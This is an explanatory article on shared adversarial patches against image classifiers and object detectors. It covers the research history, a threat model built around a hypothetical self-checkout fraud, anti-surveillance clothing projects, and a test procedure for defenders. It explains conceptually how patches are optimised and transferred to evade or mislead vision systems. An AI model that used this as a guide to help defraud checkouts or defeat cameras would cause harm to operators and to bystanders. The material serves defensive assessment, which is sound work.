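# Shared adversarial patches against image classifiers: assessing the threat and defending deployed systems

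## What an adversarial patch is and why it can be shared

An adversarial patch is a visible, bounded region of an image whose pixels someone has optimised to make a vision model err. It is usually a printed sticker placed in a camera's view, and it doesn't have to match the scene around it. One party can compute the pattern in advance and post the file for others to print. A shared patch is a pattern that others use unchanged. In most earlier research on fooling vision models, the attacker had to compute a new attack for each picture, face or object.

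### What a classifier outputs

An image classifier assigns one label to a whole image. Its input is a list of numbers, three colour values per pixel, and its output is a probability for every label it knows. The classifier picks the label with the highest probability, though some systems accept it only if that probability clears a threshold. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of the experiments below, has 1,000 labels, including "banana" and "toaster". *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) reports an ImageNet accuracy of 78.0% for Inception v3, a classifier common in this literature. That figure is clean accuracy, which is measured on images without a patch. Robust accuracy is measured on images that carry a given set of patches, and a model with high clean accuracy can have very low robust accuracy.

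Unlike a classifier, an object detector finds several objects in one image, draws a box around each and labels each box. A result about detectors may not hold for classifiers, or vice versa.

### Small changes everywhere, or a large change in one place

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image with a change too slight for a person to notice that still changes a network's prediction. Let f be the classifier, x the image and δ the change. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so it needs only f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). A targeted attack needs f(x + δ) = t, where t is a label the attacker chose beforehand. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker achieves their goal, so the same pattern can have a high untargeted rate and a low targeted one.

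Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a weighted sum to explain why an invisible change to an image can affect a classifier. Suppose a score adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. If the attacker shifts every input by a tiny ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by εmn. An image of 299 by 299 pixels, the size Inception v3 takes, holds about 268,000 numbers, so tiny shifts can add up to a large change. In the paper's best-known demonstration, the shift to each value matched the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. Linearity may not fully explain the effect. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, still found no consensus on the cause and listed gaps in the training data as a rival explanation.

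The size of a change to an image can be measured by L0, the number of pixels that differ, or by L∞, the largest difference at any single pixel. A classic adversarial example changes every pixel but keeps L∞ tiny, whereas a patch leaves most pixels alone and sets the rest to any colour. A defence that resists only small L∞ changes therefore doesn't guarantee any protection against a patch. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) used a patch of 42 by 42 pixels in a 299 by 299 image, about 2% of the area.

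The large change also helps the attacker in practice because it survives printers and cameras. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) fooled a face-recognition network digitally with an average change of 1.7 per pixel. When they printed and scanned such changes, the process alone introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel. An error that large erases the subtle change before the network receives the picture.

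Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can compute gradients, which give the direction to change each pixel to make the target label more probable. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks those internals. They often optimise the patch on a surrogate model, an accessible stand-in for the real target, and hope for transfer, which is success on a model not used in the optimisation. The term "grey-box" is best avoided because its meaning varies. Guesmi and colleagues apply it to transfer attacks, while Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, apply it to an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

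### Attacks made for one face or one sign

Sharif and colleagues got a physical attack to work by printing a pattern on the frames of eyeglasses, which covered about 6.5% of the face image. To compute a pattern, they took 30 to 50 photographs of the intended wearer and searched for colours that worked on all of them, while shifting the frames by up to three pixels and rotating them by up to four degrees. The three wearers escaped recognition in at least 80% of images, although one needed larger frames against one of the networks. Success at impersonating a particular person ranged from 16% to 100%, depending on the wearer and the target. Printing a pair cost about 22 cents. Most of the effort went into the computation, which was specific to one face. Somebody else could reprint the glasses, but the optimisation gives no reason to expect them to work on a different wearer.

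Stop-sign stickers are an intermediate case. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used a mask, a grid of ones and zeros marking where changes may go, to confine their pattern to the surface of a sign. They optimised the pattern over photographs of signs from many distances and angles. The resulting black and white stickers made a road-sign classifier label a real stop sign "Speed Limit 45" in every stationary test image and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled while driving towards it. The attack was white-box, and they left the black-box case open. The stickers would probably work as well on another stop sign, so they can be shared, but only among people who want to attack stop signs and are willing to copy the placement.

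In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed that an attack need not depend on the image. They computed a separate faint pattern for each of several networks and added it to photographs that had not been used in the computation. The pattern made for GoogLeNet changed that network's label on 78.9% of the photographs, and the one made for CaffeNet changed CaffeNet's label on 93.3%. But a pattern of this kind changes every pixel, so the attacker has to alter the image file itself and cannot simply place the pattern in the scene as a physical object.

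The other line of research dealt with viewpoint. Ordinary adversarial examples tend to stop working once the camera moves. Athalye and colleagues addressed this with a method called Expectation over Transformation. At each step of the optimisation, the computer draws random rotations, scalings and lighting changes and improves the pattern's average performance across them. They used the method to make a printed plastic turtle that Inception v3 labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and correctly in only 2. They also found that a wider range of transformations requires a larger change to the object's appearance. This is a serious drawback for an attacker who wants the change to go unnoticed, but it hardly matters to one who is willing to use a conspicuous sticker.

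### The patch objective

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, combined these ideas at Google. They looked for the patch p̂ that solves

p̂ = arg max over p of E [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ], with x drawn from X, l from L and t from T.

Here ŷ is the target label, "toaster" in their main example. The operator A rotates and scales the patch p according to t, then pastes it over the image x at location l. Pr is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target label for the resulting picture. E is the average over random draws of the image, location and transformation.

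Averaging over images rules out patterns that work only against a particular background. A pattern that exploits the sand to make the classifier label a beach photograph as a toaster doesn't help on a photograph of a kitchen, so the optimisation replaces it with one that helps on both. Averaging over locations means the user need not know where in the frame the sticker will land. Averaging over transformations covers the distance and tilt of the camera, at least within the range that T includes. The optimisation chooses only p, and because the average already covers everything the eventual user cannot know or control, the user needs no gradient, no copy of the model and no photograph of the scene.

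Karmon and colleagues in effect tested this averaging by comparing patches made without it and with it. They first optimised a patch for one image and one position. Shifting that patch by a single pixel restored the original label with high confidence, and the patch also failed on another image unless it was moved with a wide border of the old one. They then optimised patches using a random image from a set of 100 and a random position at each step. These patches made the target the top label in 89% of attempts on unseen images, or 74.1% when restricted to colours that an image can display. The classifier was Inception v3 throughout and the patches stayed at about 2% of the image, so the averaging explains most of the improvement.

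The logarithm in the objective also heavily penalizes patches that fail completely on any sizeable group of scenes. Suppose one patch gets probability 0.99 for "toaster" on half of all scenes and 0.0001 on the rest, while another gets 0.5 on every scene. Their average probabilities are nearly equal, but their average log-probabilities are about −4.6 and −0.7, so the objective strongly favors the second. This suits a patch meant for other people to use in places its maker will never visit.

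The average covers only the conditions in X, L and T. Brown and colleagues, for instance, advised keeping their printed sticker within 20 degrees of upright. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) still described universal patches as often unstable under changing physical conditions, although it was referring to attacks on detectors. The formula also contains no average over classifiers, so it makes a patch work across scenes but not necessarily across models. Brown and colleagues sought transfer between models by optimising one patch against several at once.

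### What the 2017 experiments found

The models were five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. Brown and colleagues compared four things:

- a patch optimised on one model and tested on that same model (white-box);
- a patch optimised on all five together and tested on all five (also white-box);
- a patch optimised on four models and tested on the fifth (black-box);
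- a plain picture of a toaster, as a control.

For each patch size, they digitally pasted the patch at random positions on 400 randomly chosen test images and counted how often the classifier output the target label. With 400 images, a measured rate of 90% has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way, which is precise enough for their comparison.

All the optimised patches did far better than the toaster picture, which suggests that the classifier was not just correctly reporting a toaster in front of it. Karmon and colleagues read the white-box results as about 90% success once the patch covers about 10% of the image. By the same reading, patches that Brown and colleagues disguised to resemble a tie-dye peace sign needed about 35% of the image for similar success. Both sizes are much larger than an attack on a single known image requires, because these patches have to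 work across different images.

The black-box test was fairly easy for the attacker. All five models were trained on the same photographs, and VGG-16 and VGG-19 have very similar architectures. Such similarity helps an attack transfer between models. For example, the universal perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on VGG-16 fooled VGG-19 on 73.1% of images but GoogLeNet on only 56.5%.

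In the best-known demonstration, VGG16 labels a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed sticker is placed on the table, the same model labels the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence, though the banana is still in plain view. VGG16 was one of the models used to make the sticker, so this was a white-box success. The demonstration covers a single scene, with an accompanying video, and the paper gives no success rate for printed stickers. The researchers also tried the printed patch on Demitasse, a third-party phone app whose model they had not used to make it, and found some transfer, but only when the patch filled a significant fraction of the picture. They suspected that transfer was limited because they had not optimised the patch for printable colours, but the app's unknown model and training data could explain it just as well.

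All of this is now history. The five networks date from 2014 to 2016, and the results are no guide to how often a patch would succeed on a current model, which a defender has to measure. What has lasted is the observation that the attack ["could be created offline, and then broadly shared"](#)

Brown and colleagues included a printable sticker in their paper's appendix and invited readers to try it. They also pointed out that many systems run without a person checking each input, and that anyone who notices the sticker may take it for art.

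### Why a single label is a weakness, and how detectors differ

A classifier has to choose one label even when the picture contains several things. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found that 33.3% of the images show objects from more than one class. The single official label typically reflects the search query that retrieved the photograph and often does not match the most prominent object.

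Brown and colleagues thought this forced choice explained their result. Training rewards a network for picking out the most salient item in the frame, so a patch can determine the label by being more salient than any real object. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, took the similar view that the patch puts a high-confidence "deep net toaster" into the image, which overrides the other classes.

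Karmon and colleagues disputed the salience explanation. They computed which pixels in patched images would have to change to undo the error, and found that much of the required change lay outside the patch. In some cases, very little of it was inside. This weakens the salience explanation but doesn't refute it, because the easiest place to correct an error need not be the place that caused it. Whether or not salience matters, a classifier that outputs only one label cannot report both the banana and the toaster.

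A detector can report several objects in one image, so Brown and colleagues expected a toaster patch not to affect the rest of the detector's output. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tried the original patch on Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, which still recognised the other objects in the scene. They attributed this to the roughly 20,000 candidate regions that Faster R-CNN generates for classification, far more than one patch of the original kind can influence. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), a paper on defences, credits the 2017 work with fooling object detectors, but Brown and colleagues did not test any.

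Detectors can still be attacked, but the patch has to be built for them. Lee and Kolter optimised one directly against the detector YOLOv3. They measured its effect in mean average precision, a standard score for how well a detector finds and labels objects. At the confidence threshold normally used for live video, the patch lowered the score from 40.9% to 7.2% when placed at random positions. It suppressed detection of objects it did not touch, contrary to the 2017 expectation, although a printed version had less effect on objects farther away. Lee and Kolter also found that the patches of Liu and colleagues had used colour values outside the range an image can hold. With that corrected, the same method lowered the score only to 26.8%.

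*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes detectors as harder to attack than classifiers and often the models used in practice. In many deployed systems, a detector finds and crops an object, and a classifier then labels the crop. A sticker elsewhere in the room may never reach the classifier, and the exact crop can affect whether even a sticker on the object works. Eykholt and colleagues cropped their signs by hand. When they switched to partly random crops, the stickers still produced the chosen wrong label about 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on the other.

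## Setting out the threat when one patch serves many attackers

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can do. For a shared patch, it helps to split the attacker into a maker, who optimises the pattern, a distributor, who passes on the file or the printed object, and a user, who puts it in the camera's view. The user may know nothing about neural networks, and the maker may never go near the camera. Research papers on patches usually describe one attacker who does everything, which fits the eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues because one project computed, printed and tested the pattern.

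### Maker, distributor and user

An imaginary supermarket chain has 2,000 self-checkout tills. A camera above each scale photographs loose produce, an image classifier labels it, and the till charges accordingly. An attacker puts a sticker on a bag of cherries that makes the classifier label them "onions".

| Role | Skill | Access to the model | Money | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Machine-learning expertise, or enough to run published code | A surrogate at least, sometimes the target itself | Computing time and test prints | Research, art, privacy, profit or fraud |
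| Distributor | Running a website or a shop | None | Almost nothing for a file, more for printed goods | Sales, publicity or a cause |
| User | Printing, wearing or placing an object | None beyond standing in front of the camera | A few cents for a sticker, more for a garment | Whatever the wrong answer brings |

One person can fill several roles. Brown and colleagues were both makers and distributors when they put a printable sticker in their appendix.

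Patch makers vary more than the other attackers, since inventing a new kind of attack takes a specialist but running published code takes much less skill. A maker can also get full access to a model without stealing it, by downloading one that is open source. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, used this kind of white-box access to test whether people with few resources could attack a modern open-source plate reader.

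The user's costs depend on the object. Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, an undated test of clothing meant to confuse cameras, found prices from $8 for a medical mask to $770 for a designer garment. A sticker for the supermarket attack would cost far less than the mask.

The supermarket's finished entry might read as follows. The maker has the public model that the supplier started from, but not the supplier's own version, and can test the sticker on a till only by shopping at a store. The distributor is a forum where anyone can post an image. Up to 10,000 shoppers who know nothing about the classifier print the sticker and try it once each. The chain stores its images and can update every till within 14 days. The chain can check each statement, or alter it to see how the risk changes.

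The entry should also mention the user's easiest alternative to the patch. If a shopper can already get cherries at the price of onions by pressing the onion button, the sticker adds little to the chain's losses. The sticker matters more where the classifier is used to catch people who press the wrong button.

### Where the roles fall in NIST's taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used vocabulary for such attacks as AI 100-2. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. A patch attack happens after deployment. Its goal is what the report calls an integrity violation, meaning it makes the model produce answers that suit the attacker. It requires the capability called "testing data control", the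 power to change what the model receives in use. The report lists query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the predictions, as a separate capability.

Their white-box category includes access to the model's internals, knowledge of the training data and, in what they call adaptive attacks, knowledge of the defences. Black-box attackers may still be able to query the model, and gray-box covers everything in between.

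These categories work well when one person holds both the knowledge and the capability. With a shared patch, someone who knows the model can make the sticker without controlling what any till photographs, and a shopper can use it without knowing anything about the model. By NIST's definitions the shopper is as black-box as an attacker can be, even though the sticker may come from white-box optimisation against the exact model in the till. A chain that rates the threat by what its shoppers know will therefore underestimate it.

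The knowledge category in the threat model should therefore describe the patch's maker and name the model it refers to. In the supermarket example, the maker has white-box access to the public model and black-box access to the supplier's version. "Gray-box" would also cover this case, but it wouldn't specify which access the maker has to each model.

Vassilev and colleagues' NIST report describes transfer attacks in a way that closely fits the maker of a shared patch. Some methods train a surrogate model on the target's outputs, while others use several surrogates and never query the target. The report cites research that found two main influences on transfer, the target's inherent vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. Of these, the defender has some control only over the target's vulnerability.

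### What sharing changes

A black-box attacker with query access can search for a working pattern by submitting images and checking the outputs. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An operator can look for this search, which may appear as hundreds of near-identical images from one account. Someone using a shared patch doesn't need to search, so their first image is already the attack. The patch's maker may have sent queries months earlier or may never have sent any.

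If shoppers post which stores accepted the sticker, the maker can still learn how the real target responds after handing it out, without querying the target. A report about one fixed sticker carries much less information than a query chosen by an algorithm, so this is a slow way to improve a patch. Such reports are more useful if the maker hands out many different patterns and hears which ones worked.

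Sharing a patch also multiplies attempts. Large numbers of people have already tried to fool vision systems, though not with patches. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a US identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, many of them to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. The attempts involved masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. In another case, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain. They identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation.

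This evidence suggests that attackers prefer easy methods. Computing a patch is not easy, but downloading and printing one is about as easy as putting on a mask, so sharing may make patch attacks more common. However, the same cases show that people often manage without any optimised pattern, so a shared patch won't necessarily be widely used.

Finally, the 2,000 tills run the same model on similar pictures, so a sticker that works on one will probably work on most of the others. It will fail on some because of differences in lighting and camera height. Unlike a classifier's ordinary errors, which are scattered over products and stores, a shared patch can cause the same error across many stores in the same week.

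### Ten thousand weak attempts against one strong one

Suppose one expert with a custom patch makes a single attempt and succeeds 90% of the time. Suppose also that 10,000 users of a shared patch make one attempt each, with a success rate of 1.7%. (The next section explains where the 1.7% comes from; the 90% is only an illustration.) The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate:

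expert: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

shared patch: 10,000 × 0.017 = 170

A patch that fails more than 98% of the time therefore produces about 189 times as many expected successes as the expert. With 53 users, the patch and the expert would have about the same number of expected successes. This comparison assumes the expert makes only one attempt. An expert with 189 attempts would also expect 170 successes.

If a single success would be a disaster, the relevant number is the chance of at least one success. If attempts are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.983ⁿ for n users, and it passes 90% at 135 users.

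The calculation assumes that 1.7% is the rate on this system under real conditions, that every user makes exactly one attempt, and that the defender does nothing in the meantime. It also treats all successes as equally harmful and all failures as having no consequences. At the supermarket, 170 successes at $4 each come to $680, which doesn't justify much engineering work. At a checkpoint, the same number of successes could be intolerable, although failed attempts there might also lead to arrests that deter the other users.

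The answer can depend heavily on what counts as an "attempt". If 1.7% is the rate for one photograph, and the system takes 30 and acts on any one of them, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 40%, provided the photographs are independent. They usually aren't, because consecutive frames look alike.

A classifier also mislabels some produce without a patch. If it labels cherries as onions in 0.2% of cases without the patch, the patch accounts for only 1.5 percentage points of the 1.7%, or 150 extra errors.

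Correlation between the users' outcomes leaves the expected number at 170 but can change the spread enormously. For n users with success rate p, where any two outcomes have correlation ρ, the variance is

n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ].

The standard deviation is about 13 with no correlation (ρ = 0), but a correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 130. A shared patch is likely to produce this kind of correlation because every attacker uses the same pattern against the same model.

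| How the outcomes are linked | Expected successes | What the defender would experience |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt is independent | 170 | Between about 145 and 195, in 95% of cases |
| A 10% chance that the installed model is vulnerable, and then a success rate of 17% | 170 | None in 90% of cases, about 1,700 in the rest |
| All attempts succeed or fail together | 170 | None in 98.3% of cases, all 10,000 in the rest |

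The middle row is probably closer to real deployments than either extreme. In that case, a month without incidents is weak evidence of safety, because a model that resists today's patch may become vulnerable to it after the next update. A defender with many identical units should plan for the bad case as well as the average.

### The trade-off between publishing a patch and keeping it effective

Defenders can still change the model after users have printed a patch, but the printed pattern is fixed. Defenders can also get the pattern by downloading the file, buying the product, or finding it in their own recordings, because a patch that fools the model still appears in the image. They can then search images for the pattern or train the model on it. A model trained on one patch may well fail on the next, but the maker has to produce that new patch and the users have to print it.

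Publishing the sticker gains the attacker a lot if the defender never updates, but little if the defender responds quickly. The supermarket takes 14 days to update. Suppose the 10,000 attempts arrive evenly over 100 days and the update stops the sticker completely. Only 1,400 attempts come before the update, so the expected successes fall from 170 to about 24. If the maker instead gave the sticker to 20 trusted friends, who each used it once a week for a year without the chain noticing, they would make 1,040 attempts and expect about 18 successes, nearly as many as publication achieved.

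Keeping a patch private only delays its discovery, since every use in front of a recording camera leaves the system's operator a copy. The copy may be small and blurred, and somebody has to notice it among thousands of ordinary pictures. Two projects from the summer of 2026 handle this trade-off differently.

### noRecognition

Bill Swearingen, a security professional in Kansas City, unveiled noRecognition at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas on 7 August 2026. The line of clothing, stickers and patches uses patterns meant to stop camera software from registering a person or an object. He ran 31.7 million digital tests looking for patterns that confuse several models at once, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026).

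According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Swearingen said his system had produced patterns that could defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tested. The 11 include software associated with Flock plate readers, Axon body cameras and the face-search company Clearview AI. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that beating a single model was a solved problem for him but that he was still searching for one pattern that works across many, so the result should not be read as one pattern defeating all 11. The difference matters to a wearer, who rarely knows which model a camera uses.

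A defender needs to know the attack's success rate, and the number of tests measures only effort. *DarkCogswell* (2026), a summary of the research on the amateur radio site hamradio.my, gives success rates from digital simulation. Patterns covering a whole garment prevented detection in 148 of 240 trials (61.7%) against a model from deployed cameras, and in 90% against YOLOv5, a widely used open-source detector. The project reportedly compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size, which is good practice because any covering hides part of the body. But the 61.7% is the raw rate, so some of it may come from the covering alone. The figures are also second-hand, and simulated clothing doesn't fold or fade like fabric.

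The same summary lists the 11 models as five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition networks, and traces one of the person detectors to the firmware of commercial cameras. rawveg (2026), in *The Camouflage Hoodie*, also reports that Swearingen took apart the model file from Flock's cameras. If so, "open-source" doesn't describe all 11, and the maker had white-box access to at least one deployed model. A company that installs its model in cameras on thousands of poles can't rely on secrecy alone to protect it.

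The physical evidence is thinner. At the August event, Swearingen and the YouTube channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," he said afterwards, according to TechSpot. As the maker, he was judging his own demonstration, and his remark doesn't include a success rate or specify whether the software missed the car, the number plate or both. A full-car wrap also has far more room for a pattern than a T-shirt.

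Swearingen's website shows sample patterns, but he keeps the strongest ones offline so that camera operators can't train on them. Fast Company Middle East also reports that each garment carries a pattern generated for one person. Strictly speaking, these are not shared patches, because no two buyers have the same one. The buyers share the system that generates the patterns, and its maker says it produces a new one every minute.

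Giving each buyer an individual pattern weakens a defence that looks for exact copies. It should also make the buyers' outcomes less correlated, though not independent, since all the patterns come from one generator and are used against the same models. However, the next buyer can no longer learn much from a test of one garment. An operator could buy several garments, train a defence on them and test it on others from the same source. If the defence worked on those too, the individual patterns would have offered little protection; otherwise, the operator would have to defend against the whole generator.

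The campaign shows how quickly a pool of users can form. Swearingen sought $5,000 on Kickstarter. By 4 September, rawveg reports, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103, or about $171 each. These backers are customers, and nobody knows how many will wear the clothes in front of a relevant camera.

### Simon Weckert's shirt

The Berlin artist Simon Weckert made his shirt in response to a police trial of AI video surveillance at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square and subway stop in the city. The pattern targets YOLO, a family of open-source object detectors. Many commercial cameras use a variant of it.

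In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, the reporter Jason Koebler (2026) describes trying the shirt in front of the artist's own camera, which was running YOLO. The software drew a box labelled "PERSON" around him, and the box disappeared whenever he held the shirt in front of himself. A reporter for Gizmodo got the same result with a similar detector in a web browser, which boxed the passers-by but not the wearer. These are useful outside observations, but neither was a trial with many people, distances and angles. Koebler doesn't mention holding up a plain shirt for comparison, which would have shown how much the covering alone contributed.

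Simon Weckert claims less for his shirt than some of the coverage does. Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* described it as a shirt that AI video systems cannot detect. On his own page, *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) limits the result to YOLO-based detection and says it varies with the model, distance, angle and lighting. He makes no claim about any government system. He writes that the authorities have kept the manufacturer of Berlin's system secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the shirt works against it.

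In NIST's terms, Weckert has white-box access to a surrogate and black-box access to the target, which he cannot query. The shirt may work against the police system if that system uses a model closely related to the YOLO version he attacked. Otherwise, the demonstration gives little reason to expect it to work.

He also credits published, open-source research code for the pattern, so this maker didn't have to invent the method. A buyer needs only the money for the shirt, which costs $77 according to NDTV's *German Designer Creates $77 Shirt That Tricks AI Into Ignoring You*. A camera company can buy one as easily as anyone else.

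Weckert responds to the trade-off by replacing the pattern repeatedly. He told Koebler that a new one would come out with every new version of YOLO, like a seasonal fashion collection. This plan implies that a shirt may stop working when the operator upgrades, and that an operator who stays on an old public version remains exposed to every shirt already sold for it.

### What tests of adversarial clothing leave open

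The Mozilla Foundation test is a rare buyer's comparison of clothing from several makers. The reviewer walked past a consumer security camera made by Imou, first in ordinary clothes and then in each product. All four items from Yelo Pomelo and every garment from AntiAI Clothing prevented the "human detected" alert. But the garments failed against software that estimates body pose. So clothing that beats one camera can fail against a different kind of model without the wearer knowing.

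The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) argues in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* that there is no reason to trust such clothing without serious testing, and that even tested clothing may stop working when the software is updated. People may then rely on protection they don't have. His post discusses face recognition, which differs from detecting that a person is present. The maker of noRecognition explained this difference on the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. A shirt that stops a detector from finding the wearer's body may still leave the face recognisable.

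Evading a detector across many frames is also harder than causing a single misclassification. If a shirt defeats the detector in 90% of frames and the frames are independent, the wearer has only about a 4% chance of getting through 30 frames undetected. Correlation between frames would improve those odds, but the per-frame success rate would still overstate the wearer's chance of walking past the camera undetected.

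noRecognition and Weckert's shirt both mainly attack object detectors, and both try to make something vanish. A classifier has no boxes to remove, so their success rates shouldn't go into a classifier's threat model. The division of roles, the prices and the makers' choices about publication carry over much better. The detector results do apply directly where a detector feeds the classifier, because a person or object that the detector misses never reaches the classifier at all.

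### The users' privacy and the operators' concerns

Neither maker presents himself as supplying criminals. Swearingen began the project after he considered going to a protest and wondered who could list the people there. In Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026), he stressed that the wearer still appears on video, but there is no record that "Jim walked by at 11". Weckert objects that software that can detect someone lying on the ground could send the police to homeless people.

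These worries are common and have had political effects. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) cites a count by the campaign group DeFlock that at least 100 US cities have switched off such cameras or cancelled contracts with Flock or similar companies. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, replied that people with concerns about the technology should take them to their city council. That can work where the council decides on the contract, but it doesn't help someone who has to walk past the camera tomorrow.

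Operators have reasonable concerns too. Police use these systems to search for vehicles and people of interest, and a pattern that hides a protester would also hide a suspect. A distributor has no practical way to sell only to protesters. The Berlin trial aims to recognise dangerous situations rather than faces, according to MWN Lifestyle's *'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Can Fool AI Cameras* (2026). If the shirt worked on that system, the software might also fail to raise an alarm when someone attacked the wearer. One of noRecognition's research aims, according to hamradio.my, is to make face-recognition software match the wearer to another person, which would harm someone who never chose to take part.

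A threat model can account for this by listing users with different motives separately. The shopper with the onion sticker wants a particular wrong label and gains money from it. The person in the patterned shirt usually wants no record at all, and may be acting lawfully. If an operator treated them alike and stopped everyone whose clothes confuse the software, most of the people stopped would be those who dislike the cameras or chose the shirt for its looks.

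## Measuring how a shared patch performs on your own system

The 1.7% rate in the supermarket calculation was measured on MobileNet, a small general-purpose classifier, using ImageNet photographs. The chain needs a figure for its own tills, which it can get using patches that anyone can download, its own stored pictures and a printer.

### The procedure

1. Collect public patches, such as those that researchers have released as files or included in their appendices.
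2. Paste each patch into ordinary pictures from the system's own camera, at a random position, angle and size each time, and record the classifier's answers.
3. Repeat the run with a random pattern of equal size in exactly the same places.
4. Print the patches and the random pattern, and photograph them under the conditions of use.

Every picture should get the same cropping, resizing and confidence threshold as at a real till. Patch sizes should also match the scale of the scene. If the picture covers a square tray 40 cm wide and the software shrinks it to 224 pixels wide, a 5 cm square sticker is 28 pixels wide and covers about 1.6% of the image. A 50-pixel patch would correspond to a sticker about 9 cm wide.

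For the last step, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* describes a repeatable protocol. The researchers set up life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities in a laboratory and displayed each patch on a flat screen, so that pose, position and lighting stayed the same from patch to patch. They varied the distance from 2 to 9 metres and the horizontal angle by up to 45 degrees either way, with a black screen and random noise as controls. A supermarket can likewise fix a bag of cherries in place, but it should print the patches on paper, because shoppers will and a screen gives off its own light.

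This procedure covers only static attacks. Someone who optimises a patch against the chain's own model and defences may do much better.

### What to calculate

Let f be the classifier and N the number of test images. Image i is xᵢ, its correct label is yᵢ, and xᵢ′ is the same image with the patch pasted in. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then:

clean accuracy: C = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

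robust accuracy: R = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ′) = yᵢ]

targeted attack success rate: S = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ′) = t], where t is the attacker's chosen label

For an untargeted attack, the usual success rate U is the share of correctly classified images that the classifier gets wrong once the patch is added. If the patch never corrects a mistake, U = 1 − R/C.

Many real attackers fall between these two cases. The shopper with the cherries doesn't need "onions" in particular, since any cheaper label saves money. The chain should therefore also count how often the classifier returns any label cheaper than cherries.

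The random pattern gives one more number, R₀, the accuracy when the control covers the same part of each image. It splits the total loss in two:

C − R = (C − R₀) + (R₀ − R)

The first bracket measures the harm from covering part of the picture, which a shopper could do with a blank piece of paper. The second measures the harm from the optimised pattern. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses a related measure, attack gain, which is the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it. That removes the model's ordinary errors but still includes the effect of covering part of the picture.

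The control can greatly change the conclusion. In the cut-out project's digital tests, one patch lowered the average precision of the detector DETR from 100 to 50.6, but random pixels alone lowered it to 77.7, so nearly half of the patch's apparent effect came from covering part of the image. Against YOLOv2, the detector the researchers had used to make the patch, random pixels lowered the score only to 92.2, while the patch lowered it to 16.3.

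A plain patch is worth testing as a control alongside a random one. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) pasted grey, white and random-noise patches on objects to compare them with optimised ones. On the photograph collection MS-COCO, YOLOv5 scored 53.8 with the white patch, 60.1 with the noise patch and 23.6 with the optimised patch. The optimised pattern clearly mattered, but a study with only the noise control would have overstated its effect by about six points.

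Using the same images and positions for both runs also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, out of 400 images, the classifier gets 60 right with the control and wrong with the patch, and 12 the reverse. The pattern's effect is (60 − 12)/400 = 12 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 4 points. With two separate sets of 400 images and accuracies of 80% and 68%, the margin would be about 6 points.

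### ImageNet-Patch

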